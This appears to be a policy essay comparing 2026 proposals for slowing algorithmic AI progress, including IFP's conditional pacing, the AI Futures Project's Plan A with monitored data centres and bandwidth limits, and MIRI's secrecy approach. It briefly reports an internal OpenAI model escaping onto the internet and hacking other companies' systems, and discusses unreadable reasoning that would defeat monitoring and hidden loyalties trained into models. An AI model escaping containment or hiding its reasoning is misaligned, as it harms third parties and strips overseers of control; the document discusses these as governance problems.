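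If the spending threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that cut its training costs by 90% would probably spend the savings on more experiments and larger models, and so remain covered. Better algorithms can free leading companies from a law based on a FLOP threshold, but they probably would not free them from this one. A start-up that read about the same method and spent $50 million using it would be exempt. Unlike classification, a spending threshold therefore puts duties only on the leading companies.

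Ball and Ramakrishnan also treat algorithmic secrets quite differently than MIRI does. Under their proposal, an official could check that a company protects a discovery from theft without ruling on whether anyone should have made it, and nothing would stop the company from publishing it. They deliberately leave the specific duties open and say regulation's main job for now is to help the public and government understand the risks. Their plan would probably do that well, but it wouldn't slow the improvement of algorithms unless legislators added a duty that did.

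### Automated research in 2026

When Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing, large-scale automation of AI research was mostly a plan. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so the company was assessing its own product with that product.

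Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also ran experiments nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking its work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) reviewed the wider evidence in 2026 and found it mixed. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used a simple forecast model to estimate that AI would automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But AI's general ability may not yet be rising faster as a result. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its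 Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask governments to use those tools. IFP interprets the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP notes that the letter contains no specific justification for any of these claims.

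Congress has mostly considered reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would cover any internal model that demonstrated, unprompted, an ability to substantially speed up or automate AI research. California and New York already have frontier AI laws, but IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked other companies' systems.

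In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue, Reuters reported, and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI. Neither the dialogue nor the accord limits algorithm research by researchers or their AI systems.

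### IFP's version of pacing

IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague to be a policy, and proposes a conditional version. The government and the companies would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research into serving customers, building applications, making AI safer, or defending society against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

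The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would write the guidelines. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and which lines of capability research carry less risk. IFP wants the office to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. IFP thinks much of the proposal's value is in having officials and companies plan for a slowdown before they need one, and it doesn't claim that automated research already justifies one.

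This plan would affect algorithmic progress only where AI systems do the research, and only after a threshold is crossed. People could go on inventing and publishing better methods throughout, and even the automated research might move faster than research does today. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was markedly better at cybersecurity than earlier models. IFP wants to keep jumps like that from arriving every week or every day, and says this would still leave plenty of room for rapid progress. A government that relied on a computing cap would therefore get little protection from this plan. IFP doesn't propose such a cap. It is concerned with whether defenders have enough time to react to each new ability.

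IFP's thresholds would be hard to set for some of the same reasons as ControlAI's "major role" test. IFP lists whether to limit speed or particular kinds of research as an open question. It also doesn't settle what the incentives would be, and a company that believed it was a month from a decisive lead would need a very large incentive. Moving resources to safety work would not necessarily slow capabilities progress, since the same research often improves both.

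The threat of legal action might be enough to enforce such rules within one country, but it wouldn't be enough between countries. IFP says an agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres, so much of its report is about developing better ways to verify what chips are doing. It also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, to give the United States a longer lead and more room to slow down. That is a reasonable precaution for a country that might have to act alone, but it might make Chinese officials distrust the offer of joint guidelines that IFP also recommends.

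### Plan A: more chips, slower algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this strategy and calls it Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principles are to buy time by keeping AI research at a regular pace and to stop AI projects from hoarding their secrets.

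ControlAI and MIRI would restrict computing power, but under Plan A, participating countries would let it grow while holding back algorithms, so that most improvement in AI came from larger training runs. These countries would also push companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises or methods that work only at great scale, and away from new designs that can be described in a paper.

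Under Plan A, American and Chinese officials would directly limit the rate of AI progress and could ban particular methods, such as a design that learned from much less data. The rules would apply mainly to companies' work in large data centres, so a researcher with a few chips could still look for better methods and publish them.

The plan's supplement on secrecy, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, explains how governments would see what companies were doing. All frontier training and experiments would take place in special research data centres, which American and Chinese auditors would monitor. A sealed database there would hold model weights and some of the training data, and no person could look inside it. A second database would hold nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database or buy computing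 time in the data centres to run their own experiments.

The plan would physically limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second, to prevent theft of model weights while letting other information out. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to copy out, even if nothing else were sent. The full description of a new training method might be smaller than a megabyte and could leave in a second. The limit therefore suits the plan's goals of making algorithms public and preventing model theft.

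Foreign spies and illegal projects would also see the algorithms. Plan A admits that once someone discovers a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI, "it'll go straight to the hypothetical covert projects", and that nobody could undo this. The plan says that keeping algorithms secret from a determined state is extremely difficult in any case, so its main protection is preventing the discovery of dangerous methods.

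The supplement compares three ways of letting research continue and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each, though its authors stress that they aren't security experts. In the most open arrangement, an estimated 67% would leak. In the middle one, researchers would work inside a guarded site and the public would get edited reports. About 47% would leak, mostly through what researchers remembered when they went home. In the most secret one, researchers and auditors couldn't leave the site or send messages out, and about 14% would still leak.

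These differences matter more when there is more progress to leak. The table is based on the assumption that a covert project receives the stated share of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, so 67% means about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. It excludes the project's own discoveries.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Gain to a covert project after ten years, if methods improve 3× a year | Gain if they improve 1.5× a year |
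|---|---|---|---|
| Research open to the public | 67% | 1,600× | 15× |
| Edited reports from a guarded site | 47% | 170× | 7× |
| Researchers confined to the site | 14% | 5× | 2× |

If governments slowed progress to 1.5× a year, openness would give a covert project with few chips some help, but it might still be far from superintelligence. At the usual 3×, the most open arrangement would give that project more than 300 times as much help as the most secret one. Openness is therefore an acceptable risk only if the limits on discovery are effective.

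One forum reader doubted that the limits would work and described how they might fail. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a new set of training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model also seems a little smarter, although the standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too general for anyone to reconstruct what the company did. Officials in Washington have to judge this complaint among hundreds of others, about bias, persuasion and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. No single step is a clear violation. MIRI's Research Controls division would face the same difficulty, although it would have fewer new models to judge.

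Another weakness is the growing stock of computing power, which Tom Davidson, a critic cited in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls "dry tinder". The chips do permitted work while the agreement holds, but if it broke down, their owners could quickly turn them to automated AI research, with far more computing power than they have now. IFP's plan has a milder form of this problem, because a company could move chips from serving customers back to research whenever it chose.

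Plan A suggests working out a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which it says would be easier to enforce. One supporter of that version expected algorithms to keep improving, though much more slowly without large experiments, and thought the limits might gain 15 to 30 years. This version would closely resemble MIRI's agreement without Article VIII. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains from algorithms grow with scale, which supports this approach, although the supporter's estimate of the delay is only a guess.

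The supplement also includes a fourth option, a ban on AI research that needs a lot of computing power, which it compares to MIRI's proposal. In its scenario, governments adopt the ban for about six months in 2029 while they negotiate. The supplement rejects the ban as a long-term plan, largely on the expectation that any complete halt would eventually end and the race would resume. In an online discussion, one participant defended this view by imagining a halt that lasts until 2040 while negotiations drag on. In this example, a covert project with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient during the halt and comes within a few years of automating AI research. That gain is only 1.3× to 1.6× a year, which is slow by recent standards, so the assumption is not extravagant. However, an inspector would have a good chance of finding 100,000 chips.

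### Secrecy or openness

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want the United States and China to check each other's AI work, but they disagree about who else should see it. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would keep Banned Research from spreading, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have them make sure such research spreads, at least when it is discovered in the large data centres. Each side has a good argument about one kind of violation.

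Secrecy is effective against people who break the rules using other people's ideas, such as a small group with sixteen hidden chips, while openness is effective against violations by large players. *ai 2040 transparency plan* points out that a company has a fair chance of hiding an illegal training run from a few overworked auditors. If the logs are public, the company also has to guess what thousands of strangers will check. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the plan's "beating heart" because it is also how governments would learn enough to decide what to regulate.

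Making AI research public could help governments regulate it. Today, officials who want to know whether a new method is dangerous mostly have to ask the company that invented it, because outside experts haven't seen the evidence. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a safety case, and far more people could do safety research on the latest models. The AI Futures Project says it prefers openness mainly because it worries more about poor regulation than about covert projects. It also thinks openness would make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model, because the public could follow each step of the training.

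The group's argument about incentives is less secure. Companies now race to find better algorithms because a secret method gives them an advantage, and they might have no reason to race if competitors could copy every discovery at once. The supplement's example is AI that reasons in a form people can't read. Most leading systems now write out their reasoning, which helps researchers notice when something is going wrong. A company might gain by switching to faster, unreadable reasoning, and each company has a reason to explore this in case another does. If all research were public, a company that switched would lose the ability to monitor its model and gain no advantage over rivals, who could copy the method.

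Critics replied that being first is still worth something, even if the lead lasts only a few weeks. One also noted that much of the field's progress came from researchers who gave their discoveries away, as Google's did with the transformer. Under Plan A, people who publish for reputation or enjoyment would have as much reason to look for better methods as they do now, and they could build on everyone else's latest results. Openness may well weaken the commercial motive for a race while making each researcher more productive, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

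The same critic wanted something much closer to MIRI's position. Researchers would need a security clearance to work with advanced methods, and sharing those methods would be a serious crime, as sharing some military radar technology has been since the Second World War. Chinese officials and scientists would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither government had to fear the other's secrets.

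Another participant asked what would happen if researchers under this system found a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and each could secretly use it on a modest number of chips, so the agreement would last only as long as both were too frightened to try. The critic agreed, and thought it would be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to have it, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. On that view, secrecy is useful only for the delay before the discovery.

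A supporter of Plan A answered that, besides the usual objections to restricting speech, limiting what researchers may say to one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The supporter was open to harsher rules if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage. The critic saw little use in a better-informed public, believing that the evidence of danger was already sufficient and people had failed to act on it. They disagreed partly about whether the companies should keep building new models at all. If development continues, outsiders need to see the research to check it, but if it stops there is much less to check, so MIRI's secrecy would do less harm.

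Governments can end secrecy later but can't undo a publication, so one reader of *AI 2040* argued that governments unsure which policy is right should avoid total openness. Another pointed out that people might use a new technique to improve models they have already downloaded, which is also one of MIRI's main fears. The supplement doesn't discuss such models among the downsides of openness. The downsides it lists are that companies might avoid safety tests with embarrassing results, and that the leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

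IFP would like AI companies to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail, and to publish more about how much each kind of improvement contributes to progress. It thinks the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of this, so publishing it would give little away. Sharing would be voluntary, and IFP says cutting-edge breakthroughs unknown outside the United States may be less suited to publication. It also wants American intelligence agencies to help companies guard their discoveries and to mislead spies who try to steal them.

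That would let outsiders follow the general direction of AI research while keeping the newest methods from spreading quickly. But a Chinese government wondering whether American companies had secretly found something important would learn very little from it, because the companies would hold back their most important discoveries.
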